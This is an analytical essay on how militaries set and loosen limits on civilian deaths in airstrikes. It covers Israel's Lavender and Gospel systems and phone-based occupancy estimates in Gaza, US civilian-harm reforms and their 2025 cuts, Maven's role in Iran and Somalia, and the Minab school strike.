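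The order raised the limit to 20 civilians, twice the maximum that the Times reported was rarely allowed in earlier wars. It also gave mid-ranking officers the power to risk that many civilian lives, which they had never had before.

The order also extended the cutoff to more types of target. The army had previously attacked rank-and-file fighters only when they were alone outside, but it could now attack them at home among relatives and neighbours. In +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), six intelligence officers said that "human target" used to mean a senior commander whom the army could bomb at home, and that the list of these targets held a few dozen names. After 7 October the term covered everyone in Hamas's military wing, which Israel put at about 30,000 people.

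The increase in the number of targets was probably the most important change. A cutoff of 20 expected deaths per target allows at most 600 for 30 commanders, but 600,000 for 30,000 fighters, or about a quarter of Gaza's population. Nobody expected a toll like that, but a cutoff that would allow it no longer limits the campaign as a whole.

According to Reuters, the military also removed a separate cap on the total number of civilians its strikes could put at risk each day. The American campaigns in Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria do not seem to have had a cumulative limit of this kind. Under a daily cap, if a commander risks 20 lives to kill a junior fighter in the morning, less of the allowance remains for a more important target in the evening, so somebody has to ask whether the junior fighter is worth it. Without the cap, officers could judge each strike alone.

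Reuters does not give the size of the old cap, but removing it mattered because Israel was striking so many targets. The army says it hit 15,000 in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day, compared with between about 100 and 190 a day in Israel's four previous wars in Gaza. At 430 targets a day, a cutoff of 20 per target allows up to 8,600 expected deaths daily. The actual toll was far lower. The UN's figure for 11 November was 11,078 dead, including fighters, which is less than one per target, so many of the targets must have been empty or nearly so.

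The high command accepted much more civilian harm in strikes on senior commanders. Reuters reports that on a few occasions the high command approved strikes that it knew would put as many as 100 civilians at risk. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said the army expected to kill more than 100 civilians when it bombed a battalion commander on 2 December 2023, and that it authorised about 300 deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, on 17 October. Residents and a paramedic counted between 50 and 70 dead on the first day after the strike on Nofal, and people kept digging for five days. One officer said there was "a calculation" of how many civilians each rank was worth.

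A scale like that fixes the proportionality judgement in advance, at least for the target's value. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, objected to this in The Guardian's *The machine did it coldly* (2024), much as Dorsey objects to fixed benchmarks. The article also quotes a US State Department expert who had "never remotely heard of" a ratio of 15 to one being acceptable, especially for low-ranking fighters.

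The army also made less use of "roof knocks", small strikes that warn residents to leave before the main bomb lands. This changed no cutoff, but it left more people in the buildings that were hit. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, said the practice suited rounds of fighting and not war. A warning can also let the target escape. JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* describes a commander of Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, who escaped an attempt on his life in 2014 after a roof knock. In 2023 the army struck without one, killing him and 20 members of his extended family, including a baby.

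### Counting residents by their phones

Lowering the estimate of harm also loosens a limit. The Times found that the military often estimated civilian harm with a "crude statistical model" based mainly on mobile-phone use rather than on watching the building.

In *Lavender*, officers describe how such a model could work. The software began with the number of people who lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of residents who seemed to have left the neighbourhood. If half had gone, it would count a house of ten people as five. The results were sometimes fractions of a person. In earlier wars the army had watched houses to check how many people were inside, but to save time it did not do so in this one. One officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

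The army used phone signals to estimate what share of residents had left. It divided Gaza into 620 blocks and coloured them on a map by how many people remained. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) found what looked like data from this system in the source code of the army's evacuation website, apparently left there by mistake. For each block, the data listed a population figure consistent with a ten-year-old census, the number of attacks so far and the surnames of the largest families. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the army had used the data.

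The idea has an advantage over the American formula, which takes occupancy from a table that stays the same when people flee. Udi Ben Muha, an Israeli general, told the Times in October 2023 that the system was not perfect but gave the information needed for a decision. It may have been good enough for estimating how many people were in a whole district, but it is much less reliable for a single house.

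Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 houses with ten residents each, and 700 of the 1,000 people flee. The software estimates three people in every house. But people under bombardment shelter together, as they did in Tokhar and Mosul. If the 300 who stayed are 15 to a house, 20 houses hold everyone and 80 are empty, so the estimate is correct on average but wrong for every house.

The errors would cancel out over many strikes if the army bombed houses at random, but it used tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", that alerted officers when a target came home. A man who comes home is more likely to be in one of the 20 full houses than in one of the 80 empty ones. The strikes would therefore fall mostly on houses that held 15 people but had an estimate of three, and most of them would pass even a cutoff of five. The figures are invented, but estimates like these will tend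 to be too low whenever houses are chosen because somebody is in them.

Counting phones could also make the estimate of civilian harm too low. A soldier told The Washington Post that his unit had orders to estimate the civilian toll of a planned bombing of about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software estimated how many people were in a district from the phones connecting to a nearby tower, then divided that number by the district's normal population. If the result was 25 per cent or less, a light turned green and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The soldier objected that the method ignored phones without power and children without phones.

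Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, and its bombing had damaged the phone network. Before the war, Gaza had about 1.04 million active mobile subscriptions for about 2.3 million people. If the software counted each phone as one person, it would show a district that nobody had left as about 45 per cent occupied. In that case, the light would turn green when 55 per cent of the residents were still there. The Post does not report whether the software corrected for this, though the soldier's complaint suggests that it did not.

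A percentage is also a poor substitute for a casualty estimate. A quarter of the residents is two people in an eight-person house but might be 50 in a large tower block, and both buildings could get the same green light.

In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked the army's estimates after a strike on a commander by listening to relatives' phone calls to learn how many civilians had died. The officers said the army dropped this check for low-ranking targets after 7 October, so they did not know how many people they had killed or even whether the target was among them. The Times also found that the military often failed to review civilian harm after strikes. American forces, too, rarely compared their forecasts with the outcomes.

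### Lavender and the Gospel

Two systems supplied targets. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings, and Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

The army said publicly on 2 November 2023 that its Gospel system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine generated 100 a day in the 2021 war. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that, at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the air force had run out of worthwhile targets after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 it struck at more than twice that rate for five weeks without running out.

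Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad and searched for them in data on most of Gaza's population. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant raised a person's score, as did changing phones or addresses often. Officers chose the score above which a person became a target. Four of the officers said the list held about 37,000 people at its peak.

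About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of these names by hand and found that 90 per cent had links to Hamas. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the voice on the phone was male. The Washington Post's sources said a review could take from three minutes to five hours. They also said that the number of pieces of human intelligence required to support each of Lavender's predictions fell from two to one, and that some poorly trained soldiers attacked with none.

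The score needed to treat someone as a target was also a limit, and it changed. One officer said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold." The list then began to include police officers and civil defence workers. Lavender's training data had also included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, which made the system more likely to pick out people with civilian jobs. An officer could widen the range of targets by changing the threshold setting, without a new order.

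The 90 per cent figure applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. A list of 37,000 names with 90 per cent accuracy would contain 33,300 real members. Before the war, American and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000. Islamic Jihad's members could make up the difference, but only if Lavender had found nearly everyone in both groups. The list at its longest was therefore probably less accurate than the sample.

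When a man is wrongly identified as a target, the casualty estimate is also wrong, as it is when American planners misidentify a target. The deaths of his family then bring no military advantage.

### What the army confirms and denies

The army rejects much of this account. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF (Israel Defense Forces) called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people officers could attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It said analysts must verify every target independently, and that officers weigh the expected harm and advantage of each strike individually, never by category.

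The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture by the head of data science in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a machine-learning tool for "finding new terrorists" that the army had used in Gaza in 2021, and said his staff ranked the results and chose a threshold. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology, and has confirmed that the army has a tool that works like "Where's Daddy?". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

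The army told the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but that it had always kept to the law. It called the war unprecedented and hardly comparable to others. This need not contradict its reply to the Guardian, because an army can loosen its orders without changing its reading of the law. But the Times describes an order that covered a whole class of targets, which makes the army's claim that nobody judged strikes by category less convincing.

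Several investigations support an early cutoff of 15 to 20 for low-ranking fighters. The Times had more than 25 sources who had helped choose or vet targets, and soldiers who testified to Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights group, gave a figure of about 15. Some sources may have spoken to more than one outlet, and the Guardian's report is not independent confirmation of +972 Magazine's because both use the same six officers. The evidence for the 20-second checks and the lowered scores is weaker because it comes from very few officers. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, concluded that nobody could fully verify such claims unless the army opened its systems.

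### Strikes with many deaths

Airwars counted civilian deaths in Gaza using the same method it had used in the war against Islamic State. Its *Patterns of harm analysis* compares the first 25 days of the war in Gaza with the deadliest month Airwars had previously recorded, during the battle for Mosul.

| | Iraq, March 2017 | Gaza, 7–31 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 1,470 | 5,139 |
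| Incidents with at least 10 civilian deaths | 46 | 195 |
| Incidents with at least 20 civilian deaths | 26 | 65 |

The Gaza figures are incomplete because Airwars had not yet published about 200 incidents from those weeks. The Iraqi figures may be even less complete. Airwars could name 90 per cent of the victims in Gaza but only 4 per cent in Mosul, which suggests that much less information came out of Mosul.

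Airwars concludes that each incident in Gaza killed more people than in any other conflict it has recorded, but a higher volume of attacks would explain its figures at least as well. Incidents with ten or more deaths made up just under a third of deadly incidents in Mosul and just over a third in Gaza, though Gaza had four times as many of them. Israel said it dropped 6,000 bombs in the first week, more than 850 a day. The American-led coalition's highest known daily total in Raqqa was 500.

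Death counts cannot show which limit failed. The 65 incidents with at least 20 deaths reached or exceeded what a mid-ranking officer could approve. In some, senior commanders had probably accepted a high toll in advance, and in others the estimate was probably too low. The Times used another of the group's counts, repeated in Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, of 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. Some of those strikes would have been within the officer's limit even with a perfect estimate.

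### When the limits tightened

The cutoff for low-ranking fighters went down as well as up, though the accounts do not fit together neatly.

| Period | Civilians the army would risk to kill a low-ranking fighter | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier wars | 0 | +972 Magazine |
| Order of 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 | Reuters |
| First week of the war | 15, with little real counting | +972 Magazine |
| After the first week | 5, then more again | +972 Magazine |
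| From November 2023 | Half the earlier number | Reuters |

The officer who described the drop to five said that it made attacks "really difficult", because the army could not bomb a house if the whole family was home. His remark is some of the best evidence from any of these wars that a casualty cutoff can prevent strikes. Most families fit under a limit of 15 or 20 but, provided that the estimate was right, not under a limit of five. The limit did not stay at five for long.

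+972 Magazine's sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass strikes on junior fighters at home. One officer said these strikes had lasted only a week or two. The sources cited American pressure and the need to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. They also said the tracking no longer worked because most homes were damaged or destroyed and their residents had fled. Apart from American pressure, none of these reasons concerns how many deaths were acceptable. The Times found in December 2024 that the rules were still much looser than before the war.

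Limits for senior commanders seem to have stayed high. On 13 July 2024 Israel bombed a compound in al-Mawasi, an area full of displaced people, to kill Mohammed Deif, who had survived the smaller bomb in 2003. Airwars counted at least 55 civilian deaths and possibly as many as 150.

+972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, a later investigation, drew on accounts from 15 officers in military intelligence and the Shin Bet security service. They said the army bombed residential areas when it did not know exactly where commanders were hiding underground, and authorised civilian tolls in the hundreds. They also said the army kept American officials informed of the expected casualties in real time. The army forecast a very high toll in these strikes and accepted it, so the problem was not a faulty estimate.

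### What the software added to the order

Military leaders, not the software, set the cutoff at 20 on the first day, out of fear and, by several officers' accounts, anger. Five senior officers told the Times that the prevailing mood was "harbu darbu", Hebrew slang for attacking without restraint. The army approved sweeping use of Lavender's list only about two weeks later. By then, medical workers in Gaza had counted the bodies of about 3,100 children, women and elderly men.

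The army gives another cause, saying that Hamas places its fighters and weapons among civilians. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine partly agreed, and described tunnels under schools and hospitals. But they said there was no military activity in most of the family homes the army bombed, and that the army attacked men there because they were easiest to find at home.

The lists probably contributed most by supplying so many targets. An order to attack every Hamas fighter has little effect if nobody knows who the fighters are, and a senior officer said Israel had not routinely tracked junior ones before the war. At the pace of October 2023, Kochavi's 50 targets a year would have run out in less than three hours. But a shortage of good targets might not have stopped the bombing. Half of the targets in the first five days were "power targets", such as tower blocks and public buildings, which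 the army had long bombed partly to make the population put pressure on Hamas. One officer said the air force would destroy four buildings when it knew its target was in one of them. Without Lavender, the army might have bombed just as heavily, with even less idea of whom it was hitting.

The army told The Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage. Blaise Misztal, of a pro-Israel policy institute in Washington, argued that finding targets faster makes wars shorter and so less deadly, but the war had already lasted 14 months when the Post published his view. Better information could still have made individual strikes safer. To show this, the army would need to compare its forecasts with the actual deaths, but it had stopped counting the dead in strikes on low-ranking targets.

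The automated estimate made it easier to stay under the cutoff. Before the war, an officer who wanted to show that a house held fewer than five civilians needed someone to watch it. With the phone model, he needed only a figure for the neighbourhood, and the model's errors tended to make that figure too low. The order of 7 October, which raised the cutoff to 20, does not explain this change in how civilians were counted, because an army can raise its cutoff and still count carefully.

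The software also let junior staff make decisions that their superiors used to make. One officer noticed that the number of attacks had fallen and, on his own initiative, added about 1,200 people to the system that tracked targets to their homes. He told +972 Magazine that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision, and that nobody senior had made it. Before the war, when the list had a few dozen names and each needed a long investigation, an officer of his rank could not have added so many.

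## What has governed US strikes since the cutoff was abolished?

After the Joint Chiefs of Staff dropped the cutoff from their methodology in 2018, a casualty limit could remain only in each operation's rules of engagement, which are classified. Outsiders no longer know what casualty estimate, if any, requires referring a strike to a higher commander. The Pentagon publicly built a system for finding out whom its strikes had harmed, then cut most of it in 2025. The war on Iran began about a year after the first cuts.

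### What the reforms added

The reforms began with an action plan that Lloyd Austin approved as defense secretary in August 2022, eight months after Khan's investigation appeared. According to Gersten, Austin had agreed to every strike above the limit when he was a general. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence opened in 2023 to train staff and advise commanders. That December the Pentagon issued an instruction on civilian harm, DoDI 3000.17, and the Joint Staff issued its own in July 2024.

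The Trump administration has since renamed the Pentagon the Department of War. Its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) summarises how the 2023 instruction works. The process starts with a report of harm, which may come from aircrew, a charity or social media. A cell at the regional command checks whether any US operation took place near the reported place and time, and may drop the case if it finds none. Otherwise somebody who took no part in the strike assesses the report, using drone video, planning files and sometimes interviews. The test is whether the strike "more likely than not" harmed civilians.

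This process reviews individual strikes and does not validate the estimates. If planners forecast no casualties in each of 1,000 strikes and people on the ground report harm from ten, the cell studies those ten. It learns nothing about the other 990, some of which may have killed people whose deaths nobody reported. The assessors can see the planning files, so they could record the forecast alongside the casualties they find. But the six purposes that the department lists for these assessments, which include finding the causes of harm and learning from them, do not mention testing the forecasts.

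None of the duties in the department's summary caps harm either. The department says its forces routinely follow policy standards stricter than the law requires. Any casualty limit would be among those standards, but the department does not publish them.

| Measure | Date | What it supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Set for each operation | Approval levels and any casualty limit, both classified |
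| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 2023 | Training, advice and help with reviews |
| DoDI 3000.17 | December 2023 | Review after somebody reports harm |
| Joint Staff instruction (CJCSI 5840.01) | July 2024 | Guidance on the same subject |
| Data Management Platform | Abandoned in 2025 | Would have stored the records that validation needs |

One reform changed how strikes were planned. For an earlier operation against the Houthis in Yemen, Central Command added "red teams" to challenge the planners' assumptions, along with specialists in where civilians live and gather. This was probably the most useful of the changes because it addressed mistaken identity and unseen civilians, which no cutoff can detect.

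### What the reviews found in Yemen

The United States bombed the Houthis again for 52 days, from March to May 2025. The department has concluded that three of these strikes killed 153 civilians and injured 243. Five people died in Sanaa, 80 at the port of Ras Isa and 68 near Saada. (The department's description of the Saada strike gives 47 dead and 68 injured, but its table gives the reverse, which matches its totals.) The department found no other civilian deaths from US operations in 2025, though it was still assessing 15 more incidents in Yemen and three reports from Africa. Airwars counted at least 224 civilians killed in Yemen.

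Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) places the two worst strikes among the highest civilian tolls that the United States has officially recognised in recent history. The new process can therefore produce uncomfortable findings, even though the reviewers interviewed no witnesses and visited none of the three sites. It can also correct earlier findings. In 2025, after civil society groups sent information, Africa Command used new methods to re-examine video of an April 2018 strike near El Burr, Somalia, and added a teenage boy to the two deaths it had already acknowledged.

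But the department gives no casualty forecast for any of the strikes. The strike on Ras Isa killed more than twice the 30 people whose expected deaths would have required Rumsfeld's approval in 2003. As in Gaza, though, the death toll cannot show whether commanders accepted that many deaths in advance or badly underestimated them.

### The cuts

The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) states that the center had about 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of September. The department calls this a reduction of about two-thirds, though it is more than three-quarters. It attributes the loss to a "realignment of priorities and resources", which also reduced or ended similar posts at the regional commands and stopped work on the Data Management Platform, the planned store of records on civilian harm. The department nevertheless concludes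 that the center made progress in every area Congress assigned to it, which included building that store.

In The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), two current defence officials said that the remaining nine staff are also not allowed to investigate major incidents, including the strike on a school in Iran. One said the center was "boxed out" when it tried to examine strikes in Yemen. Central Command's own team went from ten people to one, according to its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general described the civilian protection effort as largely "inactive".

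The officials are anonymous. Wes Bryant, a former head of assessments at the center, says much the same on the record, but he lost his job in the cuts. The staffing figures, however, come from the department itself. It is less clear how much difference the lost staff would have made. One defence official told The Intercept that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed center. If that is right, the cuts were more a result of the change in how strikes are governed than a cause of it.

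The department's annual report also describes a prototype AI assistant that the center built. It uses the center's guidance to answer questions about the civilian surroundings of an operation. In an Army exercise, a version connected to the military's targeting software cut the time staff needed to validate such information by 97 per cent. Three Army corps have asked for access.

"Validating" here means confirming information about the civilian environment, such as which buildings people use. The department does not claim that the software compares forecast casualties with the actual toll. The Intercept reported this as a faster way to produce civilian assessments, which could suggest that the software judges whether a strike killed anyone. The tool could still help, since leaving a school off the map can get people killed. But the department reports only how fast the staff worked, not how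 often they were right.

A study that the center commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, concluded that large-scale combat may require assessing the overall toll instead of each incident separately. Unlike a per-strike cutoff, an overall count would provide a figure to compare with a cumulative limit, but it would be a poor guide to which forecasts had been wrong.

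### Maven and the pace of the Iran war

Project Maven began as a Pentagon programme to train software to pick out vehicles and people in drone video. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after protests, and Palantir, a data company, took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports on one screen and helps staff find and choose targets. Anthropic's language model, Claude, works with it to identify points of interest, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint of a New York Times report from March 2026.

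On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), in Newsweek, reports that with Maven's help they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. The monthly figure averages about 430 a day, almost exactly the pace that Israel reported for its first five weeks in Gaza. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, states that Maven supported nearly all of 13,500 American strikes.

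Planners in a fast campaign may still have checked each target carefully. The United States chose the day the war began, so staff could have prepared the opening list weeks or months earlier. Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each takes 167 hours, a week's work for four or five people. The pressure grows later, when staff have to find and check several hundred new targets a day. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time available for reviewing each target is "exceedingly small". By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted.

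Neither O'Connor nor The Intercept gives a casualty limit for the Iran war, and it is unclear whether anyone has reported one. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the public learned of the higher limit against Islamic State through a leak, about six months after it took effect. Given the number of strikes in the Iran war, even a limit of one expected casualty per strike would have allowed 13,000 expected casualties in the first month. The actual toll was lower, though large. The World Health Organization put the dead in Iran at 3,375 before a ceasefire collapsed in the summer.

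The Pentagon also doesn't seem to know how many civilians its own strikes killed. In May, Cooper said that Central Command had one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. If just 1% of those munitions had harmed a civilian, there would have been about 136 cases. Airwars has recorded hundreds of reported incidents, though some may have been Israeli strikes, since Israel also bombed Iran.

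Hudson proposes a different kind of limit, a rule that would force a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike gravely harms civilians. Actual deaths would trigger the rule, so unlike a cutoff, it would work even when the forecast was wrong. But a commander who paused on the first day of a war would leave the enemy's missiles intact, and an enemy who knew the rule could try to fake an incident. A narrower rule that paused only strikes relying on the same source of intelligence as the harmful one would avoid most of these problems.

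### The school in Minab

Two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on the first day of the war. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers.

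President Trump has repeatedly blamed Iran for the strike on the school, but within two weeks officials were telling reporters that the Americans had fired on it by mistake. Roads had once connected the school to a base of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's ideological army, but a wall or fence separated the two by 2016. An official told The Intercept (2026) that Central Command had used long-outdated coordinates from another defence agency, and Just Security traces the error to the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding of the target. Two Israeli officials said that nobody had cross-checked the target with Israeli forces, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

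If the file still listed the school as a military building, the casualty estimate would have left out the children, and a cutoff of zero might well have allowed the strike. The failure came earlier, in the duty to take feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old intelligence shows that the United States did not meet this duty. The school had been separated from the military site in 2016, so analysts had about ten years to notice.

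The press accounts disagree about what part the software played. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the mistake was probably a common human one. By November O'Connor was listing over-reliance on AI among the explanations US officials had given, alongside outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

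These explanations are partly compatible. People made the original error years before the war, and a system that quickly shows commanders old records would pass on the mistake unless someone checked. Larry Lewis, the civilian-casualty analyst, told O'Connor that AI which simply copies existing tasks can speed up this type of error.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three sources who told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". If so, the staff were more at fault than the software, which gave the warnings but let them dismiss the alerts themselves. A cutoff, unlike an alert, takes the decision away from the person in a hurry and gives it to someone else. The Pentagon could treat the age of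 intelligence as it once treated casualties, and require a senior officer's approval for any target that nobody has checked for, say, two years.

As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings that would settle this. An independent investigation's findings reached Central Command in April, according to an official quoted by KEYT, a Californian television station. The official blamed the delay on the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*) and again in October. The Pentagon has also not published the casualty estimate for the strike, if planners made one.

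### Did Maven make strikes in Somalia deadlier?

Palantir's defence of Maven goes beyond Minab. A spokesperson told The Intercept and Airwars that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. A reasonable argument for this is that software that watches every video feed without tiring might catch some of the civilians whom analysts miss or mistake for fighters.

The longest record for testing the idea comes from Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (November 2026) uses Airwars' records to compare the two years before its introduction with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts used to calculate the death rates in the third row.

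| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from additional strikes. At the earlier death rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and deadlier strikes for the other 19. The evidence that strikes became deadlier is weak, because with so few strikes, a rise from one in seven to one in five would occur by chance about one time in four even if the underlying danger had not changed.

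The figures support Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but they do not show that Maven increased it. In March 2017, nine months before the software arrived, Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The Intercept (2020) explained that this removed the "near certainty" rule there, though the White House would neither confirm nor deny it. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have increased strikes and deaths without any software. Shabibi acknowledges these causes and adds that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

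Monthly figures would help a little. If deaths per strike rose in the spring of 2017, the orders are the likelier cause, and if they rose only in 2018, Maven becomes a more plausible one. Strike counts over a longer period already suggest that the orders better explain the number of strikes. Task & Purpose gives Airwars' counts as 219 strikes in Trump's first term and 51 in Joe Biden's four years. Biden's commanders presumably had better software than Trump's did in 2017, but they carried out less than a quarter as many strikes as in Trump's first term.

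The records are uncertain. Several forces bomb Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars' broad criteria risk attributing other countries' strikes to the United States. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, against five that the US military had confirmed. If Airwars is even roughly right, the official count is too low by far more than Airwars' is too high.

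Early Maven was also poor at detecting objects. The first models correctly detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes fewer than 10 per cent, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Shabibi draws on. Air Force Times reported that Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's overall accuracy at about 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts. The software has had more than two years to improve since then, and analysts working with it may do better than either alone, but nobody has published a figure for their combined accuracy in combat.

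Better detection would not settle the matter, because software can correctly detect a vehicle without identifying who is in it. During the American raid on Islamic State's leader in Barisha, Syria, in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, a father of five named Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

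To test Palantir's claim, the Pentagon would have to record which strikes used Maven and compare them with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules of engagement. It is moving away from the data this comparison would require. By 3 December 2026, Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia that year, about twice as many as in Biden's entire term. The command stopped publishing casualty estimates with its strike announcements in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*).

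## Does a number steady a limit or make it easier to move?

Nobody outside the Pentagon can say whether the United States accepted more civilian harm per strike in Iran in 2026 than it did against Islamic State in 2016, because no casualty limit for the Iran war is public. In Gaza, soldiers and officials told reporters the limits, and the Israeli army had raised its limit to 20 civilians per strike with a single order. The Iran case suggests that a published number can steady a limit by letting outsiders see when it changes, while the Gaza case suggests that a number makes a limit easier to move.

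### The case for steadying

The argument that a number holds a limit in place has five premises:

1. If the only rule is that harm must not be "excessive", an officer can accept five expected deaths in March and fifteen in June for similar targets, and justify both decisions in the same words.
2. With a cutoff of ten, anyone who reads the two files can see that the June strike was over the limit.
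3. A strike over the limit needs approval from someone more senior, who is usually further from the fight.
4. Each referral leaves an estimate, a name and a date, which people can compare with those of other years.
5. People loosen a limit less readily when others can see them doing it.

If all five are true, a limit with a number should move less than a limit in words.

In *Trust in Numbers*, first published in 1995, the historian Theodore Porter (2020) traces the appeal of such numbers in government and business largely to distrust. Officials whom the public trusts can rely on their own judgement, while those without that trust adopt explicit rules, which leave them less discretion but let them show that they did not simply follow their own preferences. The US Army Corps of Engineers, one of the book's main cases, made its cost-benefit analyses of dams and harbours more uniform as rivals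 and opponents attacked them. According to Surfing Complexity's *book review trust in numbers* (2024), most of the fields in the book adopted such methods under explicit political pressure that they were too weak to resist.

Air forces have a similar history. American commanders lost most of their freedom to bomb Baghdad in 1991 after one disastrous strike, and by the Kosovo war their planners had software that could show politicians a predicted toll. But Peter Gersten's account of the conference after Mullah Omar's escape reverses Porter's story. In that account, commanders wanted a number to protect their discretion, so that lawyers would stop second-guessing them.

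The fifth premise also depends on who can see the number. In *Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) argues that tacit judgement works best within close-knit groups, while explicit, impersonal methods suit distant audiences. Armed forces have mostly kept their cutoffs secret, so the outsiders who are supposed to enforce them learn of them from leaks, if at all. Within the chain of command, the people who know that a cutoff has been raised are often the ones who requested the increase.

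### The case for loosening

The opposing argument starts from the legal requirement to judge whether each target justifies the deaths a strike would cause. A cutoff settles part of that question in advance for thousands of strikes. A commander can then change the answer for all of them with one order, without having to defend any particular death. Officers whose strikes fall under the cutoff have less reason to hesitate, since a superior has already accepted that many deaths. When an estimate is slightly above the cutoff, they have a reason to look for assumptions that would lower it. If a strike kills a family, everyone involved can say they followed the procedure.

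The conclusion also assumes that a limit is hard to change all at once when it exists only in the judgement of many officers, because a commander cannot change their consciences by order. People seldom state this assumption.

Sociologists call the first step commensuration. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines it as comparing different things by a common metric and analyses it as a form of power. A casualty estimate compares only the victims this way, counting a child and a shopkeeper as one death each. The scale by rank that officers described in Gaza also compared victims with targets, and targets with one another. If the army would accept 20 civilian deaths for a junior fighter and 300 for a brigade commander, it was treating the commander as worth up to 15 junior fighters, and each junior fighter as worth up to 20 civilians. Officers could apply these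 rates of exchange even if nobody believed in them.

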